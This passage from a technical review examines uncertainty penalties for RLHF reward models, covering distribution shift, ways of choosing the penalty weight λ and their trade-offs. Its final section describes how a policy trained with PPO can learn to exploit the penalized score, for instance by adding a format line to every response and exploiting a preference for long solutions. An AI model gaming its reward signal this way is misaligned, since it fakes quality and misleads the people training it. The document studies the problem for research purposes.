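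| InfoRM's distance penalty | The initial policy's responses | PPO |

The differences between these methods are small when the reward model has been trained on the policy's own responses, but they matter a great deal when the policy starts outside the reward model's training distribution. Caution and the InfoRM penalty treat the policy's ordinary responses as safe, even if the reward model has never seen anything like them. They can therefore limit further drift, but they can't detect that the scores were unreliable from the start.

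An uncertainty penalty based on the reward model's training data can reveal that the model is being used outside its training distribution, but may not correct the resulting errors. Suppose the reward model was trained only on everyday chat, and every candidate response to a legal question has an uncertainty u between 5.0 and 5.2. The penalty then lowers all the scores by nearly the same amount and has little effect on which response scores highest. The high values of u are still useful as a warning not to rely on the reward model. PPO could reduce the penalty by making the policy write more like the reward model's training data, but this is an improvement only if the responses in that data were good.

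It is unclear whether either kind of penalty would have helped in Malik and colleagues' experiments with Llama-based reward models. The reward models' training data included the policy's own responses, so the uncertainty u would probably have been low even though PPO barely improved the policy.

A more direct remedy would be to give the reward model a few examples from the new setting. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proposes a reward model that updates its estimate and uncertainty from a few demonstrations, without retraining. This could help with unfamiliar prompts if someone can label the examples reliably.

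### Choosing λ without gold scores

Yu, Wu and Block compared values of λ by their accuracy on GSM8K, which requires correct answers. Although their formula is r − λu, the comparison used (1 − λ)·r − λu, so λ = 1 means the penalty alone:

| λ | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
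| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% |

The appendix gives the main setting as 0.8 in one place and 0.2 in another, but the main results match 0.8, which is equivalent to λ = 4 in the form r − λu. This penalty worked well on GSM8K but was too weak on BigBench-Hard, where dropping the reward score entirely doubled accuracy at n = 512. A λ tuned on familiar prompts can therefore be wrong for unfamiliar ones, where the penalty matters most.

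Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive λ from the KL penalty. They imagine an adversary who can make the reward worse than expected but pays for departing from the reward model's estimated distribution of scores. If that distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the worst case is

μ − σ²/(2β),

so λ = 1/(2β) for a variance penalty. With β = 0.05, λ is 10, and a standard deviation of 0.5 costs 2.5 points. The derivation uses the same β for the adversary's cost and the policy's KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two need not be equal, so the formula is a default and not a solution. It gives no value for best-of-n, which has no β, and it requires the variance to be well calibrated. They did not test it experimentally.

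The formula can also penalize far too much when the ensemble is small. For five scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 and β = 0.05, it gives −48, far below the lowest score. The exact expression, −β·log(average of e^(−r/β)), doesn't assume a normal distribution and gives 1.01. The sign of the adjustment also depends on whether the derivation includes an adversary. A purely Bayesian version without one adds σ²/(2β) and so favors uncertain responses.

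The PPO studies monitored u during training instead. Zhang and colleagues tried 1, 5, 10 and 15 for b², then chose the value that kept average uncertainty stable late in training and gave the highest reward on validation prompts. Miao and colleagues propose tracking the share of responses whose distance would occur less than 1% of the time under the initial policy, and using that share to tune γ or stop training early. Neither rule requires gold scores, but both depend on u rising when the reward model is wrong. If u doesn't rise, they will lead to a λ that is too small.

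A strict rule can also block real improvement, because a policy that starts to solve problems it used to fail must produce responses that were rare before. Zhang and colleagues tested a more flexible measure, a Gaussian process, and found that on summaries it rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when the proxy and gold scores still agreed. Stopping at that signal would have meant missing useful training.

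Labeling a small number of responses is a safer way to choose λ, especially for best-of-n. The developer can draw one pool of responses per prompt, find the top-scoring response under each λ, and label those responses only for prompts where they differ. PPO requires a separate training run for each λ.

### When the policy learns from the penalty

The penalized score is still a proxy, and it is wrong for responses where the reward estimate r is too high and the uncertainty estimate u is too low. Best-of-n seldom encounters such responses if the base policy rarely produces them, but PPO can make them common.

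Caution's sensitivity to format shows how this might happen. Under best-of-n, a missing answer line helps identify bad responses. A policy trained against the penalty would soon learn to add the line to every response, right or wrong. The line would then no longer help identify bad responses, and the policy could keep exploiting the reward model's preference for long solutions. Yu, Wu and Block did not test caution with reinforcement learning.

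The evidence from PPO is more encouraging, though limited. AdvPO prevented a decline in the gold score for 1,500 steps, and Coste and colleagues' ensembles remained stable for 10,000 steps with a small KL penalty. In both cases the policy could have learned to exploit the penalty during training. Neither study varied the initial distribution shift, so it is unclear whether the protection would last as long with a mismatched reward model.

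Updating the measure of familiarity during training doesn't clearly solve the problem. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) computes u by comparing each response's estimated reward distribution with those of recently sampled responses, so the baseline changes with the policy. If caution's predictor were also updated on the policy's latest responses, it would treat an exploit as typical once the exploit became common. A fixed predictor would keep flagging the exploit, but it would also keep penalizing good responses that the base policy rarely wrote.
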